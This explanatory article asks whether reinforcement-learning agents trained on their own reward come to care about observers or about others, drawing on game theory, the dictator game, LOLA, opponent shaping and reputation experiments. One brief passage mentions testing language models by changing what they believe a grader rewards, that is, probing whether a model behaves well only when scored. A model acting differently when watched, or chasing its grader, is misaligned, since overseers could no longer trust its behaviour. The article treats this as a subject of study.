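# Do artificial agents trained for their own reward come to care about observers or about others?

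## What it means for a trained agent to care about observers or about others

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by acting in an environment and receiving a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and large language models. An agent trained only on its own reward can still come to share with others, help them, or behave better when someone is watching. It may care about the others or the watcher, or it may simply have learned a routine that earns reward. Economists and psychologists have long tried to tell such cases apart in people and animals, and researchers who train artificial agents have borrowed many of their methods.

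The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a mapping from states of the environment to actions, which may fix one action for each state or give every possible action a probability. After each action the environment supplies a reward. The return is the sum of these rewards from some moment onwards, with later ones counting for less:

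G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the learner gives to reward one step later. A small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a larger γ gives future reward more importance. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that if the agent collects the same reward R at every step forever, the return is a geometric series equal to R/(1 − γ). A reward of 1 per step therefore gives a return of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 2 when γ = 0.5. Training gradually changes the policy to increase the expected return.

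None of this establishes what the trained agent is trying to achieve. During training, reward determines how the learning algorithm changes the weights, the numbers inside the agent's neural network. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, describe agents whose weights stay fixed once training ends. Such an agent can still adapt to a new situation because it has a memory of what it has just seen, but no reward signal guides the adaptation. Suppose that every recipient of help during training reciprocated. One policy helps those who will reciprocate, another helps anybody in need, and a third performs the helping action whenever a recipient comes into view. All three earn the same return, so the reward doesn't favor any of them, and they behave differently only when circumstances change.

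The closest thing to a worked-out account of how what an agent wants can differ from its reward concerns human brains. *Social drives 1*, an essay on the neuroscience of social instincts, distinguishes reward, a signal inside the brain, from desires. It describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward arrived and that now seems good as an end in itself. People usually want things like a nap or world peace, rather than the signal. The essay adds that a desire lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward, because the brain never stops learning. An agent whose weights stay fixed after training lacks that correction, so if the analogy holds, it could keep pursuing something that no longer brings reward.

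The training signal and the trained agent need separate terms. A self-focused objective is a training signal that depends only on the agent's own payoff or score. A motive is only an agent's disposition to act in certain ways under certain conditions. An observer-focused motive is a disposition to act based on what those who watch, judge or score the agent will think of it. An other-regarding motive is a disposition to act in order to improve or worsen another agent's outcome, whether or not anyone is watching, so it includes spite as well as kindness.

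An agent can hold either motive instrumentally, as a means to something else, or terminally, for its own sake. A shopkeeper who is polite because it helps him sell more cares instrumentally about his customers' opinion. If he is still polite on the day he closes the shop for good, he may care about their opinion terminally, or he may just be polite out of habit.

Researchers use various names for these motives, and sometimes use the same name for different ones. *Social preferences*, an online text on behavioural economics, treats "social preferences" and "other-regarding preferences" as synonyms covering concern about how resources are divided, concern about what people think, and the tendency to repay others in kind, so its "other-regarding" includes the observer-focused motive. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, use the terms "social image" and "audience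 effects". *Social drives 1* uses "Approval Reward" for the source of the wish to be liked and admired, and "Sympathy Reward" for the source of the wish to see friends happy. The word "intrinsic" needs the most care because it has two meanings. Mao and colleagues contrast intrinsic with instrumental motivation, which is the terminal/instrumental distinction. But in reinforcement learning, "intrinsic motivation" often refers to an extra term that a designer has added to the reward function, and an agent trained with such a term need not end up with a terminal motive of any kind.

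### Four agents that all help

In the donation game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Suppose c = 1 and b = 3, and two agents each get a turn as donor. If both help, each gives up 1 point and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If neither helps, both get 0. If only one helps, the helper ends at −1 and the other at 3. The game is a social dilemma because each agent scores one point more by withholding help, whatever the other does, yet both do better when both help than when neither does.

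Suppose four agents play the game over many rounds in a group, with other agents watching, and any help a donor receives in return comes from those who watched. All four help, but for different reasons.

The investor helps in order to be helped later, so its concern for the onlookers is purely instrumental. It gives up c = 1 point now and expects 3 points back one round later, which it values at 3γ. With γ = 0.9, that is 2.7 points, more than it gives up, but with γ below 1/3 the same agent would keep its point.

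The approval-seeker helps so that observers will think well of it, and it wants their good opinion as an end in itself. Suppose this good opinion is worth 2 points to it.

The altruist helps for the recipient's sake. For example, it might value each point the recipient gains as much as half a point of its own, so a benefit of 3 to the recipient would be worth 1.5 to the altruist.

An agent that helps out of habit keeps helping without weighing any considerations. Helping was rewarded in training, so its weights now produce the helping action in situations that resemble the training ones.

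Since 2.7, 2 and 1.5 are all larger than 1, an onlooker sees four generous agents and has no means of telling them apart.

### Five changes that separate them

Telling the four helpers apart requires changing their circumstances. Mao and colleagues give the example of a man who volunteers at a charity, perhaps to help the community and perhaps to impress a date. Seeing whether he still turns up when the date works elsewhere, or when the shifts get longer, helps show which. The table applies five such changes to the four helpers, one at a time, and assumes that training is over and that the agent notices the change.

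| Change | Investor | Approval-seeker | Altruist | Habitual helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The observer is removed: nobody can learn who helped | Stops | Stops | Still helps | Still helps |
| No future rounds remain, but others still watch | Stops | Still helps | Still helps | Still helps |
| The cost rises | Helps until the cost reaches 2.7 | Helps until the cost reaches 2 | Helps until the cost reaches 1.5 | Still helps |
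| The help becomes useless to the recipient, and only the donor knows | Still helps | Still helps | Stops | Still helps |
| The agent comes to believe that observers now favour donors who withhold | Stops | Stops | Still helps | Still helps |

No single row distinguishes all four agents, except the rising cost, where the answers depend on the numbers chosen above. Removing the observer stops both the investor and the approval-seeker from helping, but a final round with people still watching separates them. The altruist and the habitual helper both keep helping in private, so private generosity is weaker evidence of concern for others than it looks. These two differ once the help does the recipient no good. Researchers in animal behaviour have used the same test for decades. Mao and colleagues report that purposive actions stop when the experimenter removes the value of their result, while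 habits continue.

The row for rising cost is the hardest to interpret, because holding out to a high cost shows that an agent has a strong motive but not which motive it is. Mao and colleagues built an experiment with trained agents on the natural expectation that an agent with a moral reason for helping would put up with more cost than an agent without one. With the numbers above, however, the altruist gives up first and the investor last, because the stopping point depends on how much the agent values what it gets from helping, whatever that is. An altruist with a weight of 1 instead of one half would hold out until the cost reached 3, longer than the investor. An agent that ignores costs altogether may be acting out of habit.

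The rows for changing the agent's belief and for removing the observer give the same answers, but changing the belief guards against a mistake. If an observer was always in view during training, the sight of the observer may have become part of what triggers the habitual helper's action. The habit then fails when the observer leaves, and anyone running the test would wrongly conclude that the agent had been helping to please the observer. If the observer stays in view and only the agent's belief about what the observer favours changes, the cue is still there and the habit survives. Researchers have since tried this on language models by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. It is harder to do with a simple agent in a grid world, which can't be told anything new and would have to learn it from experience.

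Real agents may also have mixed motives. An agent that cares somewhat about both the recipient and its reputation may keep helping after the observer leaves, but help less often or give less. People appear to be like this.

### Weakening the observer: an experiment on people

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the first of these changes with the dictator game, in which one person, the dictator, decides how to divide a sum of money with another, who must accept the division. They review earlier work showing that an audience affects how much dictators give. In double-blind trials, dictators gave less and fewer of them split the money equally, while equal splits were far more common when dictator and recipient were face to face. Their own experiment kept the audience and varied how much it could infer.

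The subjects were 120 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in pairs. One partner in each pair, the dictator, had $20 to divide between them, but with probability p chance made the division instead. In one condition (30 pairs), chance gave one partner $20 and the other nothing; in the other condition (29 pairs, after one dropped out), it gave one $19 and the other $1. When chance made the division, each partner was equally likely to get the larger sum. Each dictator made choices for p = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. At the end, everyone in the room saw who had received what and knew p, but could not see whether chance or the dictator had made the division.

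The dictators chose only after learning that their choice would count. A dictator who cares only about money, or only about money and a fair division, therefore faces the same decision at every value of p. Only a dictator who cares what the audience will conclude has a reason to respond to p.

The dictators responded strongly. When p was 0, and every outcome was plainly the dictator's doing, 57 percent of dictators in the $0 condition and 69 percent in the $1 condition split the money equally. In the $1 condition, the share of equal splits fell to 34 percent at p = 0.75. According to *Reputation*, a chapter of the same online text on behavioural economics, a slim majority of dictators in the $0 condition already gave nothing at p = 0.25. With both conditions pooled, the drop in equal splits was clear between p = 0 and p = 0.25, weaker up to 0.5, and not statistically detectable after that.

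In the $1 condition, as p rose to 0.75, the share of dictators who gave nothing fell from 17 percent to 10, while the share who gave exactly $1 rose from 3 percent to 48. A selfish dictator with no interest in appearances would give $0, but $1 was what an unlucky recipient would have got from chance. Many dictators seem to have given $1 to make their own choice look like bad luck.

Andreoni and Bernheim write the mixture of motives as a formula for the dictator's payoff:

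U = F(1 − x, m) + t·G(x − ½)

Here x is the share the dictator gives away and 1 − x is the share kept. The letter m stands for social image, meaning how fair-minded the audience thinks the dictator is, and t for how much the dictator actually cares about fairness. F rises with money and with image, and G is highest when the split is equal. The m term is an observer-focused motive. The t term is close to an other-regarding one, though it concerns the division and not the recipient's welfare as such. The formula also explains why giving exactly half is popular. Giving slightly less than half is almost as fair and leaves the dictator with more money, so a dictator who cared about fairness and money but not image would always give a little less than half. With an audience, doing so gains the dictator only a few cents and makes them look noticeably less fair.

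The results do not show whether dictators cared about the audience's reaction for its own sake or because they might meet these people again, a distinction Andreoni and Bernheim say they did not need for their purposes. In the table's terms, their experiment weakens the observer but does not remove the future, so the result fits both the investor and the approval-seeker. The dictators who still split equally at p = 0.75 were not necessarily altruists. Chance could hide a selfish choice, but it never produced a $10–$10 division, so an equal split still earned full credit with the audience.

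After the experiment, Andreoni and Bernheim gave their subjects a questionnaire, and the reported motives matched the subjects' choices as the theory predicted. Such a check relies on people reporting their motives accurately, and Mao and colleagues observe that the charity volunteer might not be honest about his reasons, or might not know them. They propose to judge artificial agents by behaviour alone, and allow that the inner properties such judgements seem to measure may not exist in a machine. An agent has an other-regarding disposition, in the sense defined above, if it keeps helping in private, when doing so leaves it worse off, and only where the help does some good. None of the five changes tests whether the agent feels anything for the recipient.

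## Agents that learn only from their own reward in social dilemmas

The simplest way to train several agents together is to give each one a self-focused objective and let it treat the others as part of its surroundings. Researchers call such an agent an independent learner, or a naive learner. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write its update for the case of two agents:

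θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Here θ¹ and θ² are the weights of agents 1 and 2, V¹ is agent 1's expected return when they play together, and δ is the step size. The gradient ∇₁V¹ is the direction in which a small change to agent 1's weights raises V¹ fastest. The update does not include agent 2's return, V², but it does depend on agent 2's behaviour, because V¹ depends on θ². So if agent 1 gives agent 2 three points, the gift affects agent 1's learning only if it changes what agent 2 does later in a way that alters agent 1's own reward.

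Suppose two such learners play the donation game once, with b = 3 and c = 1. If agent 1 helps with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, then V¹ = 3q − p. Raising p lowers V¹ at the same rate whatever q is, so every update makes agent 1 less likely to help, and the same is true of agent 2. Refusing therefore dominates helping, and mutual refusal is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone.

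### When the partner repays

Repeating the game can change this. Suppose agent 1 plays many rounds against a partner that helps in the first round and afterwards copies agent 1's previous move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Let aₜ be 1 if agent 1 helps in round t and 0 if it refuses. Each act of help costs c immediately and brings b one round later, which is worth γb at the time of helping. Agent 1's return is therefore

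G = b + (γb − c)(a₀ + γa₁ + γ²a₂ + …)

The b at the front is the partner's opening help, which agent 1 gets whatever it does. Each act of help adds to the return if γb is greater than c, so agent 1 does best by always helping when γ > c/b and by never helping when γ < c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3, the same as for the investor in the first section. Never helping gives 3 points whatever the value of γ, while always helping gives 3 + 1.7/0.1 = 20 points at γ = 0.9 and 2.5 at γ = 0.2.

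This derivation assumes a partner that always repays. Suppose the partner helps with probability q₁ after agent 1 has helped and q₀ after agent 1 has refused. Helping now raises the chance of repayment by only q₁ − q₀, so the condition becomes γ(q₁ − q₀) > c/b. Against a partner that always refuses, the difference is zero and helping only loses points. Two agents that always refuse are therefore each making the best response to the other, even when γ is high. The repeated game has many equilibria, including this bad one and a good one. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, point out that most games of any complexity have infinitely many Nash equilibria, some of them arbitrarily bad, so it isn't enough for learners to reach an equilibrium.

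### Why two learners usually miss the good equilibrium

Foerster and colleagues tested pairs of independent learners on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent cooperates or defects. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 points subtracted from each agent's payoff every round. Cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner therefore earns more than defecting whenever γ is above 1/2, and the experiment used γ = 0.96. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

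Over 50 training runs, the learners averaged −1.98 points per round, almost exactly the score for mutual defection. They had plenty of reason to value future rewards, and their gradients were calculated exactly from both agents' policies, so neither short-sightedness nor noisy estimates can explain their failure to cooperate.

A rough calculation suggests why it happens. With these payoffs, helping increases a learner's reward only if q₁ − q₀ is above about 0.52. If a new partner's q₁ and q₀ are random numbers between 0 and 1, the difference is that large only about one time in nine. Most new learners will therefore meet a partner that does not reciprocate enough, and will learn to help less. The partner is learning in the same way. Once both refuse whatever the other does, neither has any incentive to start helping again.

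Another difficulty is that agent 2 is learning too. Agent 1's update treats agent 2's weights, θ², as fixed, but they change partly in response to how agent 1 treats agent 2. If agent 1 repaid help and punished refusals, agent 2 might learn to help. The independent learner's gradient has no term for that effect, so it does not push agent 1 toward behavior that would teach agent 2 to cooperate.

### Clean Up

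In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) studied Clean Up, a game in which cooperating takes a long series of moves rather than the single move of the prisoner's dilemma. Five players move around a grid that contains a river and an orchard. They earn points only by picking apples, which are worth 1 point each. Waste builds up in the river at random. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and beyond a certain level they stop growing. Every episode starts just beyond that level, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans the river. The river is some distance from the orchard, so while one player cleans, others can pick the apples.

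*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured what people earn in Clean Up. In the study, 120 people played in groups of five, and a player counted as cleaning in an episode if they spent at least 76 steps doing it. The table shows how many apples one player earned on average, depending on what the other four did.

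| | The other four clean | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| This player cleans | 372.2 | 150.0 |
| This player does not | 465.5 | 109.6 |

A player earned the most reward by free-riding on four cleaners, although a group of five free-riders earned less than a third as much per person as a group of five cleaners. Unlike in the donation game, a player earned more by cleaning than by free-riding when everyone else free-rode (right-hand column), so even a purely selfish player can have a reason to clean.

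In 2018 Hughes and colleagues trained artificial agents only on their own rewards, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the groups failed to reach good outcomes. They also failed in a companion game, Harvest, where apples grow back only if players leave some of the nearby ones unpicked.

Delay seems to be a large part of the problem. To benefit from cleaning, an agent has to go to the river, clean for many steps without reward, walk back, and compete for the apples. It is hard for the agent to detect that its cleaning caused the apples to grow while four other agents are moving, eating and learning. Discounting is not the obstacle, because with γ = 0.99, the value used in the 2025 experiment, an apple 100 steps away is still worth 0.37 of an apple now. The 2018 experiments also suggest that delay matters. An extra penalty for earning more than the others, a form of inequity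 aversion, got groups to clean, but the benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty.

These are early results, but in 2025 Hughes and colleagues still described most multi-agent learning algorithms as failing to cooperate in Clean Up at all, and the ones that succeed usually have some social term added to their reward. A high score in this kind of game also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is especially cooperative. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed a contest built on Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that includes Clean Up. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final evaluation covered 51 scenarios that the organisers had held back. The leading entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no prosocial ability, and the winner reportedly relied on hard-coded policies for particular environments.

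### Learners that anticipate their partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues responded to the failure in the prisoner's dilemma by changing the update. Their method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), still has the agent maximise only its own return, but it calculates that return as it will be after the partner's next learning step. The new update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ · ∇₁V¹ + δη · (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

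The first addition to θ¹ is the independent learner's update, as before, and the rest is new. ∇₂V² is the direction in which agent 2 will change its weights to raise its own return, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how that direction shifts when agent 1 changes its behaviour. ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 gains or loses from changes in agent 2, and η is the size of agent 2's step. The product of ∇₂V¹, ∇₁∇₂V² and η pushes agent 1 towards behaviour that will teach agent 2 to do things that benefit agent 1.

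In the donation game, agent 1 benefits if agent 2 learns to help more, and agent 2 will learn this if agent 1 returns help and withholds it when agent 2 refuses to help. LOLA therefore gives agent 1 an incentive to return help even before its partner does the same.

The partner's return, V², now appears in agent 1's update, but only to predict what the partner will learn, so it isn't evidence of concern for the partner. If agent 2's behaviour doesn't affect agent 1's return, ∇₂V¹ is zero and the term containing V² vanishes, however much agent 2 stands to gain or lose.

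With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Their measured probability of playing tit-for-tat was 81.0 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for independent learners. When LOLA agents had to estimate their gradients from play, they averaged −1.17 points and the probability of tit-for-tat was 66.4 percent.

Foerster and colleagues also tried LOLA in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent collect coins on a grid. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Independent learners picked up coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had direct access to their partner's weights, about 80 percent of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its actions, the share fell to around 60 percent.

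The case where only one of the two agents uses LOLA reveals more about motives. In the prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent paired with an independent learner averaged −1.28 and its partner −1.54. Both did better than two independent learners, who got −1.99 each, but the LOLA agent gained more. The partner's gain was a by-product of the LOLA agent teaching it to cooperate.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* and other follow-up work treat LOLA as evidence that self-interested agents can reach socially good outcomes with the right learning rule. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA as arrogant because a LOLA agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner it can shape, and ignores the partner's attempts to shape it back. When both use LOLA, each agent's assumption about the other is wrong. According to *LOQA* (2024), COLA tries to remove this inconsistency, while another successor,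 Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a more stable update. Many of these methods also need information that an agent would rarely have outside a laboratory, such as its partner's weights or payoffs.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues suggest that agents like these cooperate out of self-interest. They trained agents over long sequences of games, during which a naive partner was updating its policy. Because the sequences are long, these agents, which they call learning-aware, can gain reward by influencing what the partner learns.

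Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners. An extorting agent cooperates just enough to make it worthwhile for its partner to cooperate more, and then takes an unfair share of the proceeds. The agents learned to do this even when they began by defecting every time. When Meulemans and colleagues then paired two extorting agents, each pressured the other into cooperating more, and both moved towards full cooperation.

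Cooperation also emerged in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents. Playing against naive learners led the learning-aware agents to switch from constant defection to extortion, and playing against each other then led them to cooperate. A group of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. These agents never observed a partner learning, so they could not discover that reciprocating could change a partner's behaviour.

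The same explanation applies to LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking naive learning steps from the partner's current weights. With few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is trying to shape the agent in return, and the pair cooperate. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes less like the real one, both agents try to extort each other, and their rewards fall.

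Meulemans and colleagues then tested their training method in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of Clean Up in which a player can "zap" the other, temporarily freezing it. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to clean more and zap less. The naive partners earned more than they did with agents trained by the comparison methods, even though they did most of the cleaning. Two learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less.

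Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, showed that much of this machinery is unnecessary. Their agents use sequence models, neural networks that choose each action based on the history of the game. Such a network can adapt to a partner during a game while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. During training, each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents with randomly chosen policies. It was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to infer this over the 100 rounds of a game.

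With this mixture of partners, the agents learned to cooperate in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. One of the two algorithms that worked was an ordinary independent learner, with no term for the partner's learning. When Weis and colleagues removed the simple opponents, or identified each opponent to the agents at the start, training ended in mutual defection.

They traced the result in three steps. An agent trained only on the simple opponents learned to find the best response to each one within a game. A new agent, trained against that one, learned to extort it by exploiting how it adapted. Two extorting agents trained against each other then became more cooperative, as in the work of Meulemans and colleagues.

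Earlier work found that independent learners defect, but the new evidence shows that this can depend on whom they train with. That evidence comes from a two-player matrix game and small networks, and doesn't show that the same training method would lead five players to cooperate in Clean Up.

### Cooperation with help from the designer

Some other recent methods also produce cooperation without giving an agent access to its partner's reward during play, but their designers have built the partner's interests into another part of the method.

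Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a neural network to discover a learning rule instead of writing one by hand. The trained rule uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs, and it came first in their tournament, both on overall score and when paired with itself. But the rule played against itself in 40 percent of its initial training, and in those games Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two returns, so a point for the partner raised an agent's reward as much as a point of its own. The rule's good results in self-play therefore can't count as cooperation from a self-focused objective alone.

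*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that takes its partner into account when choosing an action. The agent first learns from its own reward to estimate its return from each combination of actions. When choosing, it predicts how the partner will respond to each action, estimates what it would earn in the partner's position, and adds that estimate to its own expected return. If it subtracts the estimate instead, it tries to leave the partner worse off. The agent switches between adding and subtracting depending on how the partner behaves, which can get standard learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect.

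The cooperative policy gives weight to the partner's outcome, so it comes closer than LOLA to a disposition to care about others. However, Morri and colleagues built in that weight, so the agents did not have to learn it. The estimate is also reliable only if the two agents are in similar positions.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a comparable intervention with language models. In a prisoner's dilemma, ordinary pairs ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round. Pairs in which one agent was learning to shape the other reached mutual cooperation, but only after the experimenters changed that agent's payoffs to make mutual cooperation its best outcome.

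### Reciprocity and the tests for motives

None of this requires an agent to care about its partner. Helping increases the agent's own reward because the partner will respond. The clearest way to find out whether the agent wants anything else is to see if it still helps when the partner can't respond.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents of Meulemans and colleagues encouraged naive learners to cooperate in the early games of a sequence, then exploited that cooperation towards the end, when they had little future reward left to protect. The investor in the first section does the same when no rounds remain. An altruist would have kept helping, so the agents' behaviour is some evidence that they did not care about the other players.

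Hughes and colleagues ran a more direct test in 2018, using games modelled on the dictator game. Two agents sat in separate rooms, and one could press a button that affected the other's apples. In one game, pressing it gave the presser's remaining apples to the other agent. In another, it created extra apples for the other agent without reducing the presser's supply. In a third, it destroyed the other agent's apples without benefiting the presser. The agents trained on their own reward showed neither kindness nor spite. They did not press the button in any of the three games, as expected of selfish agents.

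That is good evidence that training an agent for its own reward does not make it care about others when their outcomes never affect that reward. It doesn't show what would happen to an agent that had first spent a long time in a world where help was returned. Such an agent might keep helping from habit, or conceivably because it had come to value the other's gain. A better test would be to move it into the game with the free gift, with its weights fixed.

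Some of the reciprocating agents are too simple to have a motive in any meaningful sense. A tit-for-tat policy in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities, and its only input is what happened in the previous round. If its help stopped benefiting the partner, the policy would act the same way. It would also keep cooperating in the last round, because it has no information about when the game ends. By the tests in the first section, it is a habitual helper whose habit depends on the partner's last move. The reward lost by helping was weighed against future returns during training, and the finished policy does not repeat that comparison.

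The sequence-model agents are closer to real investors because they adjust to each partner. Weis and colleagues trained one agent only against simple opponents, and it learned to find the best response to each one. The best response to a partner that helps unconditionally is to accept the help and give nothing back, so an agent that always chose the best response would treat its most generous partner worst.

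## Reputation records and agents that want only their own payoff

Tit-for-tat works when the same two agents keep meeting. In a large group, a donor may never see the recipient again, so it can't count on the recipient to return the favour. Other agents may still reward the donor if they find out what it did. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and it gives even an agent that wants only its own payoff a reason to maintain a good reputation.

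A donor meets a recipient and either helps or refuses. An observer sees this and uses an assessment rule to give the donor a new reputation, often just "good" or "bad". The donor's later partners learn this reputation and can help the donor if it is good or refuse if it is bad. The observer may be a central record-keeper or another member of the group who tells others, as language-model agents do when they gossip.

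### When a record makes helping pay

Suppose everyone else helps partners with a good reputation and refuses partners with a bad one. An agent in good standing meets a recipient who is also in good standing. By refusing, the agent saves c, but its reputation turns bad. Its next partner learns of this with probability q and, if so, withholds the benefit b. If the agent helps in that next round, it regains its good standing, so the refusal costs it exactly one later benefit. Helping therefore pays when

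qγb > c

With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the left-hand side is 2.7q, so q must exceed about 0.37. At q = 0.5, refusing saves 1 point now but loses 1.35 later on average. At q = 0.2, it loses only 0.54, so the agent does best to refuse, and below the threshold a learner's choice no longer depends on who saw it.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived the same condition for agents trained by Q-learning. A Q-learning agent estimates the return from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. For agents that always refuse to help partners with a bad reputation, helping those with a good one is a stable policy if and only if qγb > c.

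The condition assumes that other agents already act on reputations. If none do, helping only loses points, as it does with a partner that never repays. A population in which no one helps is therefore also stable, even if every agent can see everything the others do.

### One refusal under two assessment rules

The assessment rule matters most when a donor meets someone with a bad reputation. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) describes four well-known rules that differ only in how they treat these encounters.

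| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose agent B has a bad reputation because it refused to help someone, and agent A now refuses to help B. Image scoring depends only on what A did, so A's reputation becomes bad. Under stern judging, the refusal counts as justified, so A's reputation stays good.

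If q is 0.9, a good reputation is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43 points to A. Under image scoring, A saves 1 point by refusing B but loses 2.43, so it does better to help B, however many others B has refused. But if every agent learns this, they all help everybody, and an agent no longer loses anything by having a bad reputation, so refusing becomes the better choice again. Image scoring therefore can't keep self-interested learners helping agents with good reputations and refusing those with bad ones unless something else makes them refuse.

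Under stern judging, A would lose 1 point by helping B and would also lose its good reputation, so it is 3.43 points better off refusing. A loses nothing by punishing B, and bad reputations still have consequences. A selfish agent's treatment of B depends entirely on which rule the observers use, whereas the altruist of the first section would help B under either rule, as long as the help did B enough good.

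In their image-scoring simulation, Geng and colleagues avoided the problem by supplying the punishment themselves. They made all 100 agents always refuse bad recipients, so the agents learned only whether to help good ones. Each agent's reward was its own payoff alone. With b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.999 and q = 0.9, agents whose initial estimates favoured refusal learned to help.

Geng and colleagues also studied the "leading eight", a family of assessment rules that allow justified refusals. When reputations are almost always visible, cooperation is stable under all eight rules if γ > c/b. In simulations, agents that began by refusing everyone could learn the cooperative strategy that goes with each rule. Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to random variation between the small batches of encounters the agents learned from, which could push them out of mutual refusal.

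### Learners that disagree about what "good" means

An earlier experiment had much less success. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten Q-learners under stern judging, which a central authority applied for them. In each encounter, both agents chose whether to help. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of 200 random encounters each, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

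When the benefit was five times the cost, the agents cooperated barely more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Models in which agents copy their more successful neighbours predict at least 70 percent cooperation at that ratio for a group of this size. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, cooperation reached only about 40 percent.

One difficulty is that the agents have to learn what the reputation labels, 1 and 0, mean. Under stern judging, an agent gets a 1 for helping a 1 or refusing a 0, and a 0 otherwise. If all agents help 1s and refuse 0s, they all end up labelled 1 and help one another. If they all do the reverse, they all end up labelled 0 and also help one another. Either convention works when everyone follows it, but not when the population is divided between them, because the two groups' choices offset each other and neither label brings much more help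 than the other.

Anastassacos and colleagues first dealt with this by planting agents that always helped agents labelled 1 and refused those labelled 0. With a benefit of five times the cost, cooperation jumped once planted agents made up 20 percent of the population. The condition above predicts roughly this threshold. If two of the ten agents are planted, a learner's next partner is one of them with probability 2/9. A label of 1 is then worth 0.99 × 5 × 2/9 = 1.1 points, slightly more than the cost of helping, which is 1, even if no other learner responds to labels. With one planted agent, it would be worth only 0.55. The learners still pursued only their own payoff, and most came to use the planted agents' strategy.

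The researchers also tried what they call an introspective reward. Part of each agent's reward became the payoff that its policy would earn against a copy of itself. A policy that helps earns b − c against its copy, while one that refuses earns nothing. If this term has weight w and the copy simply does what the agent does, helping changes the agent's reward by

−(1 − w)c + w(b − c) = wb − c

With b = 5 and c = 1, helping increases an agent's reward whenever w is above 0.2, even if nobody keeps a record. Cooperation under the introspective reward is therefore weak evidence that reputation can motivate a selfish agent. Agents given this reward also still split sometimes between the two conventions for the labels, and cooperation peaked at about 75 percent. Combining the reward with 5 percent planted agents raised cooperation to at least 90 percent.

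### Insiders and outsiders

Smit and Santos asked what happens when observers judge encounters within a group differently from encounters between groups. Their simulated population had a majority group of 45 agents and a minority group of 5, which differed only in size. Each agent could see whether its partner belonged to its own group and whether the partner's reputation was good or bad.

They first calculated which combinations of rule and behaviour would be stable. If the majority helps nobody, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still sustain cooperation among its members if the minority helps nobody. Some biased rules allow a stable outcome in which majority members help only one another and minority members help nobody, while other biased rules allow fair cooperation. The rules that did best on both cooperation and fairness used either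 stern judging or simple standing for each type of encounter.

Smit and Santos then trained Q-learners for 250,000 interactions in each of 50 runs. When the benefit of helping was ten times the cost, stern judging came close to the calculated levels of cooperation and fairness, while several other rules that had looked promising fell short. With smaller benefits, success depended on how many agents started with estimates that favoured helping partners with good reputations. These agents kept learning, unlike the planted agents of Anastassacos and colleagues.

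Each agent's reward was its own payoff, but the designers built the link between past generosity and later help into the learning rule. Whenever an agent received help, the rule credited the benefit to that agent's most recent act as a donor. In most settings, a learner would have to discover this link for itself.

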